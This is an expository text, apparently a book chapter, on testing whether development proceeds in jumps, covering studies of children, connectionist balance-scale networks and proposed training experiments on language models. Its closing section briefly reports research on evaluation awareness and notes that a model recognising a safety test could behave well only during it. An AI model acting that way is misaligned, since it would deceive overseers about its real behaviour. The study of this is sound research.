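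Van Maanen first checked this with simulations. Accuracy ranged from 67% to 84% when the simulated people moved their boundary, and from 68% to 80% when they mixed in guesses. You couldn't tell from accuracy alone which they were doing, but only the mixtures had a common crossing point. He then reanalysed data from 20 people who had judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with instructions to be fast, accurate or both. The crossing points differed, and the data were 53 times as likely under a model with several crossing points as under a model with one.

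Van Maanen also objects that Dutilh and his colleagues never included a model with an adjustable boundary in their comparison. But his own result doesn't rule out theirs, because an instruction to hurry might make people prepare their movements as well as guess more often, which would remove the common crossing point. He also suggests that people may guess when an experiment encourages it and adjust their boundary when guessing never pays. Dutilh's rewards for accuracy went down to nothing, so both results could be right.

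### Moving lights and strong opinions

Hysteresis has been reported for longer in perception. *Transitions in complex systems* mentions a 1957 paper in which the psychologist S. S. Stevens reported it in people's judgments of brightness and loudness when he varied the stimuli from low to high and back. Stevens said he was not sure he knew how to explain it.

Ploeger and her colleagues went further by designing their experiments around the cusp. The experiments had sixteen participants and used two kinds of display, the rectangle of flashing lights and one that varied luminance contrast. For each display, the researchers first changed only the normal variable, then also changed a possible splitting variable. The results supported the prediction that hysteresis and divergence occur together.

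The study had only 16 viewers, compared with 314 children on the balance scale, but sample size matters less here because an experimenter can repeat the sweep with the same viewer. Each child went through the distance series once and may have learned from it. The method also rules out slow reports as an explanation for the hysteresis, which most hysteresis experiments cannot do.

The attitude data are much harder to interpret. In a survey that Samuel Stouffer and colleagues published in 1949, people rated their attitude to demobilisation from 0 (unfavourable) to 6 (favourable), and how strongly they felt about their answer from 0 to 5. Van der Maas and two colleagues reanalysed the answers in 2003 and found that attitudes were normally distributed among people with weak feelings but formed two clusters among people with strong feelings. When van der Maas later fitted the cusp to these data,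 strength of feeling affected only the splitting variable, as he had expected.

This looks more convincing than the narrow result from the profit-sharing survey, but the two questions aren't really independent. Someone who answers 3 on the first scale has no clear preference to feel strongly about, so few people in the middle will have strong feelings, however opinions develop. Like the profit-sharing survey, this one asked each person only once, so it cannot show whether people's views drifted apart.

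### An infant's first shifts of gaze

In the first weeks of life, babies have trouble looking away from something that has caught their attention. By about four months, they can look away quickly and reliably. In *A phase transition in infants' ability to disengage visual attention*, Butcher and Kalverboer followed 16 healthy infants to find out whether this change was a jump.

The researchers saw each baby ten times, about every two weeks, between the ages of 6 weeks and 6 months. A bright moving pattern appeared on a central screen, and once the baby was looking at it, a second pattern appeared to the left or right for five seconds. The researchers counted how often the baby looked at the second pattern. In some trials the central pattern disappeared when the second one came on, to check that the baby could see and respond to the new pattern.

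Fourteen of the 16 infants went from looking across in 10% or less of the trials to more than 70% within four to six weeks. During this time, they looked at the second pattern in 70–100% of the trials where nothing competed with it, so the early failures weren't due to poor eyesight.

Butcher and Kalverboer then compared a jump with fast growth in each infant, which the main conservation study had not done. A curve with two levels explained an average of 79.9% of the variance, and a logistic growth curve explained 72.0%. The difference was not significant, and in 10 of the 16 infants the two curves fitted about equally well. This is hardly surprising, since each infant had only ten sessions, two weeks apart.

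The scores clearly formed more than one cluster, but it wasn't clear that there were exactly two. One method favoured two peaks over three by a small margin. A mixture model with two groups explained 88.5% of the variance, and a model with three explained 99.4%. The researchers called this a slight improvement and tentatively concluded that there were two clusters with an inaccessible region between them. But adding the third group also produced a large drop in the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is similar to the BIC, from 771 to 730. A third group doesn't have to mean a third peak, but this result gives little support to the idea of an empty middle, and the distribution also had two small peaks there.

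The researchers were more confident about anomalous variance. In five infants, at least a quarter of the trials just before and during the first big increase showed intermediate behaviour, in which the baby moved its eyes only partway or looked across only after both patterns had gone. The researchers counted this as one form of the flag. It could equally be evidence for gradual change, since moving the eyes partway should be unstable in a jump. If variance had risen for the reason given by the cusp model, response times should have become erratic at the same time as the frequency of looking. This happened during the transition in only one infant.

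Butcher and Kalverboer reached no definite conclusion, which seems right. They recommended testing for hysteresis by gradually changing the fineness of detail in one pattern while keeping the other constant. In *Are there phase transitions in the development of eye-hand coordination?* (1994), Wimmers, Savelsbergh and colleagues proposed a similar programme for reaching and grasping in the first six months of life. They proposed looking for sudden jumps, anomalous variance, bimodality and hysteresis.

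Six of the babies made a smooth, swift transition, but most reached a temporary plateau or fell back before they stabilised. Work on motor learning suggests a possible reason for such differences. In *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, Zanone and Kelso (1992) studied people learning to coordinate movements in a new rhythm. Whether the change was abrupt or gradual depended on whether the new pattern cooperated or competed with the learner's existing tendencies. Some learners also showed a measurable loss of stability. If this holds for other skills, the same task could be learned in a jump by one person and gradually by another.

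### Tasks with one flag or none

For many tasks, researchers have only looked at the distribution of scores. In a card-sorting task for three- and four-year-olds, the child sorts cards by colour and then has to switch to shape, or the other way round. According to *Detecting categorical individual differences in developmental data* (2023), children either pass or fail. This is bimodality, which fast growth can also produce.

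Children typically begin to pass standard tests of whether they understand that another person can believe something untrue at about age four. This understanding of false belief seems an obvious candidate for the same flags, but no study seems to have tested it with more than one, and van der Maas doesn't use it as an example in *Transitions in complex systems*. A standard task often comes down to one question with a right and a wrong answer, so a researcher would need a set of such questions even to look for two clusters.

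Arithmetic failed at this first step, as van der Maas's fruitless search for bimodality showed.

The next table compares these tasks with conservation. It leaves out divergence of linear response and critical slowing down, which none of these studies set out to test as flags.

| Task | Sudden jump | Bimodality | Inaccessibility | Hysteresis | Divergence | Anomalous variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
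| Conservation | Found | Found | Few middle scores; not tested directly | Inconclusive | Not tested | Weak evidence |
| Balance scale, Rule I to Rule II | Found | Found | Few middle scores; not tested directly | Seven children in Experiment 1; reported again across both experiments | Not found | Not tested |
| Word decisions under time pressure | Not tested separately | Found in response times | Found | Found | Not tested | Not tested |
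| Apparent motion | Found | Not tested separately | Not tested | Found | Found | Not tested |
| Attitude to demobilisation | Not tested | Found among people with strong feelings | Not tested | Not tested | Found, but only in a single survey | Not tested |
| Infants' shifts of gaze | Could not be told from fast growth | Tentative | Tentative | Not tested | Not tested | Found in one of two forms |
| Card sorting | Not tested | Found | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
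| Arithmetic | Not tested | Not found | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| False belief | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

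## Can a network that learns gradually produce the same signs?

On the balance scale, a simulated network that improves in tiny steps has produced the same four flags that Jansen and van der Maas found in children. Gradual learning alone produced bimodality and a shortage of middle scores. Sudden jumps and hysteresis appeared only after Schapiro and McClelland let the network's answers influence how it handled the next problem, and this feedback may itself create two stable states.

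### A network without rules

In 1989 the psychologist James McClelland built a connectionist model of the balance scale, a network of simple units that stores its knowledge in the strengths of the connections between them. It has 20 input units, four hidden units and two output units. Five inputs represent the number of weights on the left, from one to five, and another five represent which peg they are on. The other ten do the same for the right. Each problem switches on four inputs.

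Two of the hidden units receive only the inputs for weight, and the other two only those for distance. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by the connection strengths, adds up the results and turns this net input into an activation between 0 and 1:

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−net))

The output units, one for "left side down" and one for "right side down", do the same with the activations of the hidden units. The answer counts as "left side down" if the left output is above 2/3, "right side down" if it is below 1/3, and "balance" if it is in between.

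*Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) describes learning as comparing the network's prediction with what happened and adjusting each connection in proportion to how much the adjustment would reduce the error. This is usually done by back-propagation, which passes the errors back from the outputs to the earlier connections. The training set contains all 625 combinations of one to five weights on one peg per side, plus nine extra copies of the 125 problems in which both sides use the same peg. The distances therefore differ in only 500 of the 1,750 problems, so the network comes to rely on weight first. McClelland suggested that children might favour weight for the same reason, but also considered that distance may be harder to grasp because it depends on where the pivot is.

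Nothing in the network stores a rule, and no single adjustment is large. Learning can still speed up and slow down. Take a stripped-down network with one connection of strength a into a hidden unit and one of strength b out of it, and suppose that the correct answer requires ab = 1. The error is (1 − ab)²/2, so training changes a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). If a and b start out equal, their product p grows according to

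dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

This is logistic growth. While both connections are weak, strengthening either one has little effect, so progress starts slowly and then accelerates. Even this tiny network shows fast but gradual growth, the main rival explanation for a steep curve.

### The verdict of 1996

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's simulations and tested the network for catastrophe flags. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, another name for connectionist models.) They found no evidence of stage transitions, and concluded that such networks could not reproduce the evidence that the same kind of analysis had found in children.

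*An Experimental Test of Rule-like Network Performance* (Raijmakers and Molenaar, 1996), a short companion paper, also tests whether the network learned anything like a rule. The task uses shapes that are round or triangular and black or white. The learner first discovers which ones earn a reward, and then the rewards change without warning. In a reversal, the rewarded and unrewarded shapes swap. In an extradimensional shift, colour matters instead of shape, or the other way round. People older than about six learn the reversal faster, while animals learn the extradimensional shift faster. The human result suggests that people have formed a concept such as "shape matters" and only need to switch which shape is rewarded.

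Most of the networks behaved like the animals. One design learned both shifts equally fast, but its errors from trial to trial matched those of four-year-olds and the predictions of behaviourist theory. Raijmakers and Molenaar suggested adding "a sort of attention" to the network, which is roughly what Schapiro and McClelland did 13 years later.

For the flags themselves, the 1996 result was encouraging. A system that learned gradually had failed the test, as it should.

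### Testing a frozen network

Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task* (2009), gave the original network nearly the same test that Jansen and van der Maas had given to 314 children. They trained it ten times from different random starting connection strengths, and tested it after every pass through the training set from the fifth to the sixtieth. This produced 560 sessions, each representing one child, during which the connection strengths did not change. The network had only five pegs on each side, so the difference in distance rose from one to four and fell again, whereas for the children it rose to five.

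The network's scores were bimodal, with clusters in the same places as the children's. The gap between the clusters was clear on the divergence test and less clear on the others. Bimodality and a gap between clusters can therefore appear without a jump, which agrees with the earlier calculation that logistic growth produces two clusters.

The 560 sessions contained 91 Maxwell patterns but no jump or hysteresis patterns. This was almost inevitable, because a frozen network without noise always gives the same answer to the same problem, so it has to switch back at exactly the difference where it switched up.

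### Letting the answers feed back

Schapiro and McClelland then made two changes. They added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the net inputs during testing. They also gave the network a form of attention, which they called gain. A hidden unit's activation became

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−g × net))

with one gain g for the two weight units and another for the two distance units. Raising the distance gain gives distance more influence on the answer. The gains start at 1 in each session and change after every problem:

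1. The network produces two outputs, for example 0.83 and 0.21.
2. The left output is above 2/3, so the answer counts as "left side down".
3. The program rewrites this answer as the definite pattern 1 and 0. For "balance" the pattern would be 0.5 and 0.5.
4. It treats the differences between the pattern and the outputs, here 0.17 and −0.21, as errors and passes them back to the hidden units. Each hidden unit i receives an error term δᵢ.
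5. It multiplies each unit's δᵢ by that unit's net input, adds up the products for the pair, and adds the total to the old gain: g_new = g_old + c Σ δᵢ netᵢ. The rate c was 1.
6. The network answers the next problem with the new gains.

Whichever answer the network has just given, the rule only makes its next outputs more like a definite answer. The network never receives feedback on whether its answer was right.

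With these changes, 30 networks went through 1,680 sessions and produced 34 hysteresis patterns, 87 jumps and 92 Maxwell patterns. The next table compares the networks with the children on the series with changing distances.

| Pattern | Children | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always wrong, as under Rule I | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Always right, as under Rule II | 32.5% | 51.0% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
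| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Maxwell pattern | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Any other pattern | 15.9% | 6.8% |
| Missing answers | 5.7% | none |

When the series repeated the same problem throughout, only 16 sessions showed any of the three patterns. Like the children, the network improved from pretest to posttest and showed no divergence.

The close agreement is partly due to tuning. Schapiro and McClelland tried other noise levels and rates of gain adjustment and found none that fitted better, and they chose the range of training to match the children's overall performance. But adjusting two settings and a range gives little freedom to fit a whole table of frequencies, and nothing guaranteed that the hysteresis rate would match so closely.

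### Did the children change gradually?

If the network's results resemble the children's, perhaps the children were also learning gradually. Schapiro and McClelland looked for signs of gradual change in the children's scores. Of the 155 children who scored one on the pretest, the typical score under Rule I, 54 scored higher on the posttest. Thirty-one of these (57%) scored two or three, between the typical scores of the two rules. In the network, 58 of 65 such improvements (89%) ended at two or three. Schapiro and McClelland concluded that change was often graded in children, though some changed more abruptly.

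But a child who has jumped to Rule II can still make a careless mistake. Jansen and van der Maas estimated that, on the posttest, children in their Rule II group got each distance problem right 84% of the time, the weight problem 95% and the conflict-distance problem 6%. Children in the Rule I group got each distance or conflict-distance problem right 3% of the time and always got the weight problem right. We can use these rates to calculate what the posttest scores would be if every child had either stayed with Rule I or jumped to Rule II. For 99 children to score one again, as they did, about 112 must have stayed and about 41 jumped.

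| Posttest score after a pretest score of one | Children | Two rules with mistakes | Network, scaled to 54 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 17 | 15 | 32 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| 4 | 20 | 23 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The two-rule account puts 55% of the improved scores between the rules, close to the 57% observed, and it fits much better than the network does. This doesn't independently confirm a jump, because Jansen and van der Maas estimated the rates from the same posttest, and children who were gradually becoming sensitive to distance could have lowered the 84%. But it does mean that the middle scores aren't evidence against a jump. The network also went from a score of one to a score of four in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 13% for the children. More noise made its scores more variable but didn't add leaps of this kind.

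The particular problems the children got right are better evidence for gradual change. Thomas, McClelland and colleagues write in *Dynamical and Connectionist Approaches to Development* that children who solved only some of the distance problems tended to solve those with larger differences in distance. Careless mistakes would not depend so closely on distance. Jansen and van der Maas had themselves identified a group of children with this pattern in 2002.

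The sizes of the shifts are harder to interpret. Three of the seven children with hysteresis switched back one step lower than they had switched up, three switched back two steps lower and one three steps lower. In the network, 27 of the 34 shifts were one step and seven were two. Schapiro and McClelland took the small shifts as a sign of graded sensitivity. However, four of the seven children first answered correctly at a difference of five, which the network never encountered. The children and the network therefore behaved rather differently, despite their similar rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

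Many of the sudden jumps were also tiny. In 13 of the children's 26 jumps, and in 82 of the network's 87, only the first answer in the series was wrong. A Rule II child who made one mistake at the start would produce the same record. By contrast, five children first answered correctly at a difference of four and stayed correct as the difference shrank back to one. The network never did this in 1,680 sessions, though at the children's rate it would have done so about 27 times.

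Some of these children may have learned during the test that distance matters. Schapiro and McClelland accept that a few children may really have changed abruptly, and suggest that a different kind of network might produce larger jumps.

### Is the extended network still gradual?

Jansen and van der Maas treated hysteresis as sufficient evidence of a discontinuity. That claim is wrong if the extended network is purely gradual, but if the network contains a hidden jump, hysteresis may have been a correct sign of it.

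Schapiro and McClelland considered this possibility and rejected it. Most of the network's improvements ended between the rules, its hysteresis was small, and its jumps happened at small differences in distance. Thomas and colleagues also doubt that the model has a real phase transition, because the patterns seem to come from small changes in activation.

These replies are about the size of the changes, but the test of a jump is stability, and even a small change can separate two stable states. The gain rule is a plausible source of such states because it rewards whichever answer the network has just given.

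A simplified version shows how this could work. Leave out the noise, treat the hidden units as linear, and let the greater distance always be on the left. Let s be the strength of the distance evidence, 0.3 for each peg of difference. The left output is then

L = 1 / (1 + exp(−gs))

and the answer is correct if gs is above ln 2, or about 0.69. With a rate of 1, the gain changes after each problem by 2s(t − L)L(1 − L), where t is 1 after the answer "left side down" and 0.5 after "balance". Starting from a gain of 1, the series goes as follows:

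| Difference in distance | Gain | Left output | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | Balance (wrong) |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.64 | Balance (wrong) |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 | Left (right) |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.78 | Left (right) |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.74 | Left (right) |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.68 | Left (right) |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.60 | Balance (wrong) |

The network switches to the correct answer when the difference rises to three, and it still answers correctly when the difference falls back to two. This is hysteresis with a shift of one step, the most common kind in the real simulation. If the gain had stayed at 1, the result would have been a Maxwell pattern.

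With the difference held at two, the border between the answers lies at a gain of 0.69/0.6, or about 1.16. If the same problem is repeated, a network that arrives with a gain of 0.99 answers "balance", which lowers its gain, so it keeps answering "balance". A network that arrives with a gain of 1.24 answers correctly, which raises its gain, so it keeps answering correctly. Networks near the border therefore move away from it. By the definition used for children, this process has two stable forms of behaviour with an unstable point between them.

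But it isn't a cusp. In the cusp model, the lower valley disappears if α rises far enough, no matter how slowly. In the simplified network, the "balance" answer reinforces itself at every difference. If an experimenter repeats the two-peg problem a dozen times before going on, the gain falls so low that the network answers "balance" even at four pegs. A slower sweep would therefore remove the upward switch.

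More importantly, the two stable answers arise within the test session, not over the months of learning that the training represents. The gain returns to 1 before every session, while the connections keep changing gradually. Hysteresis within one session can therefore show a real tendency to persist in an answer for a few minutes without proving that development jumped between stages. That seems the best reading of the 2009 result. Hysteresis still has some value as a sign of feedback.

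The full network is easy to examine, so there is no need to rely on the simplified version. One check would be to switch off the gain adjustment and keep the noise. Noise alone should produce hysteresis about as often as the reversed pattern, in which the switch back comes at a larger difference, whereas feedback should favour hysteresis. The published counts don't list reversed patterns separately. They would be among the "other" patterns, which cover 50 children and 115 network sessions. Another check would be to present the same halfway problem repeatedly, starting from a low gain and then from a high one, and see whether the answers remain different.

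The equivalent for children would be a single distance problem a day. If the cusp model describes development, a child in transition should tend to keep using the same rule from one day to the next. If the persistence comes from short-lived attention, each day's answer should depend only on what the child has learned.

Another experiment by Schapiro and McClelland also suggests that feedback causes the hysteresis. They let the network's answers change its connections, rather than its attention, during the test, and discarded the changes afterwards. This again produced hysteresis and jumps, two supposed signs of a move to a higher stage, but the posttest scores got worse. The network had become biased towards one side because the greater distance was always on that side in the earlier problems. In the posttest distance problems, the greater distance was on the other side.

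### Rules that produce the same patterns

A model with explicit rules can also produce these patterns. *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas, 2003) describes one built in ACT-R, a general framework for simulating thought with stored facts and if-then rules. The model searches for differences between the two sides of the scale. When the difference in distance is conspicuous enough, it retrieves distance as a property to compare. It either uses distance fully or ignores it.

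Each retrieval makes the next one easier. A small effect produces the Maxwell pattern, a larger one hysteresis, and a still larger one a sudden jump. The extended network works on the same principle, since using distance once makes it more likely to use distance again. We therefore can't tell from these patterns whether the child is following a rule or weighing distance by degrees.

Schapiro and McClelland prefer their own model because they compared its frequencies with the children's, which van Rijn and his colleagues had not done. Their network also learns from experience to use distance, while the ACT-R model has built-in changes in sensitivity to weight and distance at certain points in development. Both are fair advantages, but the first is weaker than it looks, given the large changes that the network rarely or never produced.

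Other researchers tried to settle the matter by comparing whole patterns of answers. In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007) applied latent class analysis to cascade-correlation networks, which add hidden units as they learn. They found strong signs that the networks could not master torque and that they acquired some rules never seen in people. In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) replied that the method tends to find small, unreliable groups, both in simulated data and in psychological studies, so the strange rules might not be real. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen responded in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* with new simulations in which latent class analysis detected small groups reliably.

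Schapiro and McClelland also found a problem in the analysis of the children's data. In the original analysis, the share of children using Rule II fell from 39% on the pretest to 32% on the posttest, although scores had improved. Jansen and van der Maas had fitted three groups to the pretest and four to the posttest, where a new Rule III group contained 21% of the children. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the same groups to both tests, the share using Rule II rose, from 39% to 50% with one set of groups and from 24% to 32% with the other. A researcher's choice of groups can therefore reverse an apparent trend, though this doesn't make latent class analysis useless.

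### Networks with loops

McClelland's original network sends activity in one direction only, from inputs to outputs. Once its connections are fixed, each problem has exactly one output. A network whose units feed activity back to one another can have several. The simplest example is a single unit with activity x, an outside input h and a connection of strength w to itself:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx + h)

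The function tanh keeps the activity between −1 and 1. When x and h are small, the right-hand side is approximately h + (w − 1)x − w³x³/3. Apart from the scale, this is the cusp model, with h as the normal variable and w − 1 as the splitting variable. At w = 1.5 and h = 0, the unit can settle at either −0.86 or 0.86. It moves from the lower state to the upper one when h rises above about 0.21, and moves back when h falls below about −0.21.

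Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) studied larger networks of this kind in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*. In one network, simulated nerve cells start out unconnected and gradually grow towards each other. Their average activity rises abruptly while the connections are still strengthening smoothly. The cause is a fold bifurcation, where a stable state and an unstable one meet and disappear, as they do at the edge of the cusp.

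They found fold bifurcations again when they varied how far the excitatory and inhibitory connections reached in a network that sorts patterns into categories. On one side of a bifurcation, a single unit is active and stands for the whole category. On the other, several units can be active together, so the category may be spread across them. Raijmakers and Molenaar argued that a network could acquire a new kind of knowledge this way without any new units. They were answering the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a mind can become more powerful only if something is added to it.

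So in 1996 only one design, McClelland's network, had failed, and Raijmakers and colleagues went too far when they concluded that PDP networks lack the ability to reproduce the children's results. These looped networks show that a growing brain could jump, but they don't show that it does so when a child learns to take distance into account, and Raijmakers and Molenaar did not test them on the balance scale.

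## How would the signs be tested in a trained AI model?

A language model is far larger than the networks that learned the balance scale, but it also learns in small steps. During pretraining, it reads text and gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next, and a program slightly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the loss. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

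Scale can mean the number of parameters (connection strengths) or the amount of data or computation. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so a new seed gives a new run of the same training setup. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training.

### Sudden abilities and harsh scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues called this kind of change a phase transition.

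In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
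| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model that improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.99 seems to learn almost nothing in the first half of that range and almost everything in the second. A pass mark misleads in the same way when it makes a steadily improving child seem to jump.

Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six of the tasks that showed sudden gains, and it was improving even in small models whose accuracy was flat. But they thought harsh scoring did not fully explain the sudden gains, because these also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, then tried continuous scores on two multiple-choice exams. Whether the score was the number of correct answers, the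 probability of the correct choice or the squared error, performance began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

Newer work has found sharp changes within single training runs too. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability that Pythia models, a public family with many saved checkpoints, gave to the correct next token. It stayed very low, then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. But these checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so a smooth climb over 800 steps could look the same. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) take a third position, that a sudden gain with scale can reflect a smoothly rising chance that a run succeeds.

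The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Even a sharp change in a continuous score can have gradual causes. The survey describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads (the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use) each improved gradually but together produced a sharp transition.

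*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives a change of score, test items and prompt, and whether there is a mechanism behind it. These checks are sensible, but most concern the shape of a curve. The best catastrophe flags, such as hysteresis, avoid the scoring problem. If p switches upward at one value of a control variable and back at another, p¹⁰ does too, because each value of p gives exactly one value of p¹⁰. A pass mark also can't create hysteresis. If p depends only on the present conditions, it crosses the pass mark at the same point in both directions, which gives a Maxwell pattern.

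### Choosing what to vary

The best behavioural variable is a continuous measure of one narrow skill, such as the loss on a single kind of problem. A broad benchmark averages over skills that a model may learn at different times, which can hide jumps just as averaging over children does. Barez and colleagues describe a method that groups training examples by how their losses change. They used it to find concepts that a model had learned abruptly, even though the overall loss showed no sudden change.

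If the data, the step size and the grader all stay the same, training time is not a control variable, even though most learning curves plot it on the horizontal axis. More training only lets the ball keep rolling. A long plateau followed by sudden improvement could happen on ground that never changes, as in the earlier example of a ball just past the edge.

To hold conditions constant halfway, a researcher has to keep training the model with the same data and settings and see whether its score changes. Pausing the training doesn't test this, because a model whose connections have stopped changing keeps the same score even if further training would change it.

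Training time is better understood as a path along which conditions inside the model change. A slow change, such as improvement in an earlier skill that the new one depends on, may trigger a sudden jump in performance, as growing capacity was supposed to do in children. The learning curve shows when the jump happened, but not which condition caused it or what would happen if that condition were reversed.

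The mix of training data is a much better candidate. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the biographies' facts a model could recall. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, recall was still near zero after the researchers trained the model 16 times as long, by which point it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The thresholds also appeared in the loss, so harsh scoring did not create them.

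This still doesn't prove that there are two stable states. Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity, with a model storing biographies only when that reduces its total loss more than using the same capacity for web text. In a simple version of this explanation, a model with capacity M uses an amount m for biographies. The loss on web text, F(M − m), falls with diminishing returns as web text gets more capacity, and the loss on biographies falls linearly with m. Total loss then has only one minimum for any data mix. If F is almost straight over the relevant range, a small change in the mix can move that minimum from storing no biographies to storing nearly all of them. This change would be very sharp, but it would still be gradual acceleration.

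A calculation for a much simpler network does give two valleys. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single layer that learns to copy the previous token, with the number of training examples as the control variable. With the usual form of attention, the two valleys coexist, and the copying valley becomes the deeper one at about 300 examples. With a simplified, linear form of attention, the network first starts to use all the tokens equally and then shifts smoothly towards copying. The calculation shows which state the data favour, and Lavie and colleagues treat whether training reaches that state as a separate question. A network that stayed in the shallower valley past about 300 examples would show the delay that produces hysteresis.

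Regularisation, which usually means a penalty on large connection strengths, might serve as a splitting variable. Adding a penalty of λy²/2 to the cusp's potential replaces β with β − λ, so a large enough λ removes the second valley. A real penalty acts on the connections and not directly on the score, so this calculation is only a reason to try regularisation.

### Eight signs as training experiments

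Researchers can copy a checkpoint exactly, treat each copy differently, and return to the same starting point as often as they like. They can therefore design an experiment for every flag, including those that nobody could test directly in children.

| Flag | Experiment | Result that would suggest gradual change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden jump | Change the data mix in small steps, train until the score settles at each step, and measure it | Finer steps reveal stable scores in between |
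| Bimodality | Train many seeds under identical conditions | The clusters merge with further training |
| Inaccessibility | Push copies to a middle score with a little extra training, restore the normal conditions and train on | The copies stay in the middle |
| Hysteresis | Raise the share of one kind of data in small steps, then lower it | The gap between the two switches closes when each step lasts longer |
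| Divergence | Start from nearly identical copies and slowly weaken the regularisation | Their final difference stays in proportion to the initial one |
| Anomalous variance | Train copies of one checkpoint on the same data in different orders, and compare the spread at several data mixes | The spread rises and falls again while the score passes through stable values |
| Divergence of linear response | Change the data mix by the same small amount at several points, and measure how far the score moves | The response peaks, but every score along the way is stable |
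| Critical slowing down | Train briefly on contrary examples, restore the normal mix and count the steps to recovery | Recovery slows, but every score along the way is stable |

Most of the resources should go to testing hysteresis and inaccessibility, for the same reasons as in children. Because models can be copied, researchers can also run a simpler test than a full sweep. They can take one checkpoint with a low score and one with a high score, then train both under the same conditions. The scores should converge if there is only one valley and stay apart if there are two.

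Baherwani and colleagues came close to such a test. They took the last checkpoint before a model acquired an ability and made some of its attention heads use their patterns from the next checkpoint. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. But they imposed the patterns only while the model was answering. To find out whether the ability was already a stable state, they would have had to change the earlier model's connections to produce the new patterns, continue training, and see whether the patterns lasted.

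### What fits badly

Most training runs end because the budget runs out, not because the model is close to the equilibrium that the cusp model assumes. Developers also commonly make each training step smaller towards the end of a run, which makes almost any score look stable. Waiting for equilibrium can take a very long time. When Gu and colleagues lowered the share of biographies, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially with the inverse of that share.

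Slow learning can look like hysteresis, as slow reporting can in experiments on perception. A model with a single valley might need about 1,000 steps to catch up with a change. If the control variable rose from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps and then fell at the same speed, the model would switch at a value about 0.2 higher on the way up than on the way down. With 100,000 steps each way, the gap would shrink to about 0.02.

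In reinforcement learning, a slower sweep may not be enough, because training can only reward what the model tries. In a simple model, a strategy used in a share p of the attempts spreads at the rate kp(1 − p), where k depends on how much better it scores than the alternative. Its share takes 2.2/k units of time to grow from 10% to 50%, and 6.9/k to grow from 0.1% to 50%. The strategy keeps getting rarer while it scores worse, so a slower sweep leaves it rarer by the time it starts to score better. It then takes longer to return, and the old behaviour looks stable long after it has stopped being the better one. Researchers can limit this delay by prompting the model to try the strategy in, say, 1% of the attempts.

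A single score also leaves out most of what has changed in a network. Two copies with the same score may have very different connections, and a model that has lost a skill may relearn it faster than one that never had it. So the model may not be back in its old state even if lowering the share of some data returns its score to the old value.

Model size is even harder to work with, because researchers usually train each size as a separate network that starts from random connections. They can't take a trained model smoothly from 7 billion parameters to 14 billion and back. A series of sizes may show a threshold, and several seeds at each size may show two clusters, but the series cannot show hysteresis because each size is always approached from the same untrained state.

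### Recognising a test

Researchers have measured whether models of different sizes can tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a safety test could behave well only during the test. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for this distinction in the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the distinction grows smoothly with model size, following a power law. They left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend and which they suspected had been trained on test material.

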